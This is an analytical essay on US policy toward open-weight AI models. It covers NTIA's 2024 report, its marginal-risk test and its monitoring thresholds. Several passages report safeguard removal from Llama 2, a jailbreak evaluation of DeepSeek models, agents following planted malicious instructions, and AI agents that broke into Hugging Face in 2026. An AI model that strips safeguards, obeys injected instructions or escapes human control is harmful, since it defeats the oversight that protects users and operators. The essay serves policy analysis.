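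Supporters of public weights replied that some research is impossible through an API. Stanford HAI said that weights were essential for several kinds of research on safety, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Kapoor and colleagues gave two further reasons. Companies regularly retire closed models, and outside researchers can then no longer repeat experiments on them. Safety filters can also interfere with research, as they would have with a study that simulated how people behave online, including toxic remarks. Google, which also sells closed models, told NTIA that researchers had used BERT, an early open language model, to develop a method for reducing gender bias.

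These are good reasons for researchers to have the weights, but they do not show that everyone must have them. A developer could keep old versions available, switch off the filters and let approved researchers study the weights on secure computers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested something similar for safety testing. But the developer would then choose the researchers, and it might turn away those most likely to embarrass it. A regulator could choose them instead, though someone would still have to decide who qualified.

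Structured access is a poorer substitute for open weights when the user is a business. Companies told CDT in interviews that closed developers often changed their APIs, models and terms of service, which made it hard to keep a product stable. A model's safeguards could also make it harder for a company to stress-test its own application. A company that has the weights can keep using one version for as long as it likes, which supports the Linux Foundation's 2026 argument about control.

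In its response, CDT cited the Foundation's 2023 study *Measuring the Economic Value of Open Source*, in which businesses estimated that they would have to spend four times as much on software without open source. A separate Harvard Business School analysis put the figure at 3.5 times. Both figures are about ordinary software, and CDT cautioned that the history of open source did not guarantee the same benefits from open models. For open models, CDT gave usage figures, such as Meta's report of over 100 million Llama downloads by December 2023. Downloads indicate demand, but not how many of those users could have managed with an API.

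### What counts as open, and who profits

NTIA had asked respondents to help define openness, and they did not agree on how to do so. Kapoor and colleagues called a model open if its weights were widely available, even if the licence restricted its use and the developer kept everything else private. They admitted this was a simplification but chose it because many of the risks begin when the developer gives up control of the weights. CDT also included models with restrictive licences but warned that "open source" and "open AI" did not always mean the same thing.

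The Open Source Initiative wanted a recognised definition of open-source AI. In its published comment, *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models*, it cited the record of open-source software to argue for the benefits of open models, and described how it was consulting different groups on the definition. Hugging Face (2024), which called itself an open platform for AI, argued that developers should release much more than weights if outsiders are to find flaws and biases. In a passage that NTIA quoted, it said the release should include training data and the evaluation method, and warned that poor documentation could make this scrutiny less effective.

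The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework of March 2024 is one of the stricter definitions of openness, because it requires open licences and several components besides the weights. It conflicts with the position of Meta, one of the Foundation's most important members. Meta told NTIA that open source "democratizes access" to AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's summary, but the Model Openness Framework had rejected the Llama 2 licence as not open source. The difference matters because a company that builds a product on Llama 2 may later find that the licence forbids what it wants to do.

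Respondents also disagreed about how much open weights would weaken the largest companies. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), commenting with two other civil rights and policy groups, accepted that open models might increase competition, but only if people could run them at the necessary scale. In the passages that NTIA quoted, the groups pointed out that the major cloud companies hosted competitors' models by choice and could make those models harder or more expensive to use than their own.

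CDT saw a precedent for open-weight AI in Google, which gave away the Android operating system and the code behind its Chrome browser. These releases created competition for Apple and Microsoft and let many phone makers enter the market, but also increased Google's power. Stanford HAI thought open weights could increase competition among companies that build AI applications, but were unlikely to do so among makers of specialised chips or providers of computing power.

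In its 2026 statement, the Linux Foundation was more optimistic and expected open weights to increase competition among chipmakers as well as developers. It did not address the ACLU's concern about cloud companies, several of which are its members. A small company that downloads a model for free may still have to rent the computers to run it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

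## NTIA's report of July 2024 and what became of its recommendations

NTIA's report, published on 30 July 2024, recommended monitoring and no immediate restrictions. NTIA (2024) described this in its press release as "embracing openness". FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* describes the report as "ultimately inconclusive" on whether restrictions are needed, which is closer to what NTIA wrote in the report.

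### A test with three conditions

NTIA turned the idea of marginal risk into a test, which it also applied to benefits. A risk had to meet three conditions:

1. It differs in size between open dual-use models and closed ones.
2. It is greater for dual-use models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
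3. It comes from future open models, over and above those that people can already download.

The third condition matters mainly for restrictions on weights, because the government cannot recall a model that has already spread. Suppose an existing open model explains how to carry out a cyberattack. A new open model that explains it equally well poses no marginal risk, so blocking its release would achieve little. If the new model could carry out the attack by itself, the added danger would count as marginal risk.

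NTIA did not apply the test strictly. The best-documented harm in the report is the use of open models to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. One of the models involved, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, far fewer than a dual-use model. The second condition seems to exclude harms that small models cause just as well, and the third excludes models that people already have. NTIA called the images a marginal risk anyway and said it was extrapolating from smaller models. This made little difference to its advice, because restricting dual-use models would not have covered the models people were using to make the images.

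### Weapons, cyberattacks and competition

NTIA thought existing models gave no more help with weapons than the internet did. It was less sure about biological design tools, which help scientists understand and design molecules such as proteins and DNA. A design tool might produce something new, whereas a language model mostly passes on information already available. Design tools with over 10 billion parameters were only just appearing, and NTIA wanted officials to consider sufficiently capable ones of any size. An endnote to its finding on weapons lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a possible counterexample.

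Safety training would not have prevented misuse of a dangerous open model. NTIA cited research showing that the safeguards on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 could be removed for less than $200.

NTIA expected open models' largest near-term effect on cyberattacks to be in phishing and other ways of tricking people. It cited a report that criminals had used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. But attackers already had good tools and might not want to spend time adapting a model. Defenders benefit too, because they can fine-tune an open model to detect threats and run it on their own sensitive data. NTIA concluded that the marginal risk was uncertain and probably depended on the type of attack and the attacker's existing skills.

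NTIA's findings on competition were mixed. An advanced model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, which favours companies that can afford the initial cost. NTIA put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. It estimated that Meta would spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed budget for a national AI research resource was $2.6 billion over six years. Open weights let a small company build an application without paying to train a model, and make it easier to change suppliers. But open weights were unlikely to have much effect on competition among the developers of the most advanced models. NTIA warned that they could make the market look more competitive than it was if a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

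NTIA did not decide whether the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, overall or in any of these areas, saying that models were changing too quickly.

### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict open weights, for example through a ban, export controls or compulsory staged release. Restrictions might keep a model trained on biological data away from people who wanted to make a weapon, or slow military research in rival countries. But they would hinder outside safety research, and investment might move abroad. The risk would remain if other countries allowed developers to publish equally capable models. Courts might also find that some restrictions violated the First Amendment.

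The second policy was to monitor the models and prepare to respond. This would give the government time to hire experts and let it aim any restriction at a particular danger. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive, that compulsory disclosures could burden small companies and expose trade secrets, and that a badly run programme might spend public money without reducing the risk much.

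The third was to accept openness or promote it through subsidies or government purchasing. This would place the lightest burden on developers, but NTIA thought it would leave the government less able to understand new risks or prepare for them.

NTIA chose the second policy and added some support for openness, such as research funding and possible subsidies. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine definitively either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. Some coverage omitted that NTIA had not ruled out restrictions. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* reported that NTIA had found that the weights of such models "should be publicly available".

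NTIA favored allowing releases despite the uncertainty because it thought a ban would prevent researchers, companies and officials from learning about the models. This argument is good where the possible harm is limited, but it is weaker for a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, because a rule introduced after the release would come too late. To address this problem, NTIA proposed looking for warning signs in closed models before open ones caught up.

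### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it

In the first step of NTIA's cycle, the government would collect evidence by supporting research, standardising tests and, where it had the legal authority, requiring audits of some closed models. NTIA wanted to include closed models because their abilities were a good guide to what open models could do later. It also recommended that the government define which dual-use models developers should test before publishing the weights.

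For each risk, officials would keep one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as the number of people using a system.

The second step was to compare the evidence with the thresholds. A central measure was what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. In a hypothetical case where officials need three months to confirm a danger and four to introduce a rule, a nine-month runway leaves them two months to spare. With a six-month runway, the open model arrives a month before the rule.

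NTIA did not want officials to judge models by size alone. It pointed out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better on several tests than Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion. Only Llama 2 70B, the older model, met the Executive Order's definition. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including the training data, the range of tasks a model could perform and the number of people using it.

In the third step, the government would consider acting once a risk had crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It might restrict the weights, but other measures could work better. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) gave the example of restricting materials needed to make a biological weapon.

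The report's appendix shows how such a decision might work. The risk is that AI models enable more people to make a weapon. Officials ask how much training a person would need to make it with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The two answers select a cell in this grid:

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
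| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers stand for these responses:

- **0:** do nothing.
- **1:** restrict open weights and access to closed models, for particular classes of model.
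- **2:** restrict the materials.
- **3:** control the fine-tuning of closed models on certain kinds of data, such as biological data.

In NTIA's example, a model enables someone with a specialised master's degree to make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The grid gives "1 or 2", so officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If they regulate the materials heavily, the case moves to the bottom row, where the response for someone with a master's degree is to do nothing. If a later model then made the weapon feasible for a hobbyist, the only response left in the grid would be to restrict the models, because the materials would already be heavily regulated.

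NTIA presented the grid as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to specialists. The grid records what a person can do with a model but leaves out what the same person could do with a search engine. NTIA wanted experts to consider how much additional help the model gave. Without that step, officials using the grid could restrict a model that added almost nothing.

### The Linux Foundation's influence

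There is no direct evidence that the Linux Foundation influenced the report. NTIA did not mention the Foundation in the body or in any of the 286 endnotes, and it did not cite the Model Openness Framework. It described openness as a spectrum, citing work by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, whereas the framework treats openness as all or nothing.

PyTorch, a Foundation project, appears in two endnotes. One links to a PyTorch tutorial, and the other quotes a 2021 Brookings Institution article arguing that Google and Facebook may have strengthened their market positions by releasing their AI tools, including PyTorch. Neither endnote concerns the Foundation's views.

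The Foundation may have had some indirect influence. NTIA cited CDT's comment on the importance of open-source software, and CDT had used the Foundation's 2023 study of the economic value of such software. NTIA also quoted several of the Foundation's members, but they were commenting on their own behalf and had their own reasons to support open models.

The outcome suited the Foundation and many others. IBM told Nextgov that it was pleased with the report. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* welcomed the decision not to restrict open models, and so did Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had also sent comments. Even the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had not asked for immediate export controls. NTIA could have reached the same conclusion without hearing from the Foundation. Better evidence of influence would be a citation, a distinctive proposal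 that NTIA adopted, or a record of a meeting that changed a draft.

### Federal policy after the report

The report advised President Biden, who left office less than six months later. NTIA had cited the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, which covered developers' safety tests of some dual-use models, as a significant step towards better evidence. When President Trump rescinded the Order in January 2025, the government lost one of the sources of evidence that NTIA had been counting on.

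The new administration favoured open models even more strongly. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, the White House wrote that developers should decide whether to release their weights and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It wanted leading American open models to become global standards, and asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. This is close to NTIA's third policy.

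The plan kept parts of the second. It asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. It also called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, which controls materials instead of models. But it did not adopt NTIA's system of thresholds for deciding when to restrict weights.

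Federal attention to the risks of open models shifted towards Chinese ones. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task.

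The second result is useful to a company choosing a model, because it concerns attacks on the company's own systems. The first is less useful for judging the risk of publishing weights, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards without a jailbreak. Neither result measures marginal risk as NTIA defined it, because CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, not open models with closed ones.

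By November 2026, some members of Congress wanted to restrict the use of Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) described a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The chairs recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing more American open models. The proposed restrictions would limit who could use certain weights, whereas NTIA had mainly considered restricting who could publish or access them. They could protect government systems from a flawed or compromised model, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading one.

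### The lag between closed and open models

NTIA's plan depended on enough time passing between warning signs in a closed model and the release of an equally capable open model. In 2024, respondents disagreed about how long this lag was. In comments that NTIA quoted, the Center for AI Policy used scores on standard tests to estimate a lag of about 1.5 years, and Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, thought the lag was shrinking. By its count, an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2, but Llama 2 had taken only about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that no general estimate was possible. Withers suggested that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the lag.

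The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged closed ones by about three months on average, using an index that combines many tests. The methods differ, so the figures do not prove that the lag had shrunk since 2024, but they do not suggest that it had grown. Open models might also catch up quickly in programming and slowly in biology, so officials would need to know the lag for the ability that worried them. If it is roughly three months for a dangerous ability, the government would have to test closed models before or very soon after their release and have a response ready.

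### Premises that no longer hold

Some of the facts behind the report changed quickly. NTIA wrote that no open text-to-image model had over 10 billion parameters. Two days after the report came out, the German company Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, which had 12 billion.

NTIA also wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. It hoped that other countries would build on American models and rely less on models from America's rivals. The House chairs' 2026 report describes almost the reverse, with American companies building on Chinese models.

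The finding that no model gave more help with weapons than the internet may no longer hold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous, but it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Claude Opus 4 was a closed model, but under NTIA's approach it was a warning about the open models that would follow.

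The premise about AI agents is now the most outdated. In an endnote, NTIA wrote that agents could not independently perform complex or open-ended tasks, which limited the harm they could do if they escaped human control. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 performed such a task. NTIA cited the immaturity of agents as its reason for not discussing loss of control in more depth, so the report offers little guidance on whether publishing a capable agent's weights would make that danger worse.
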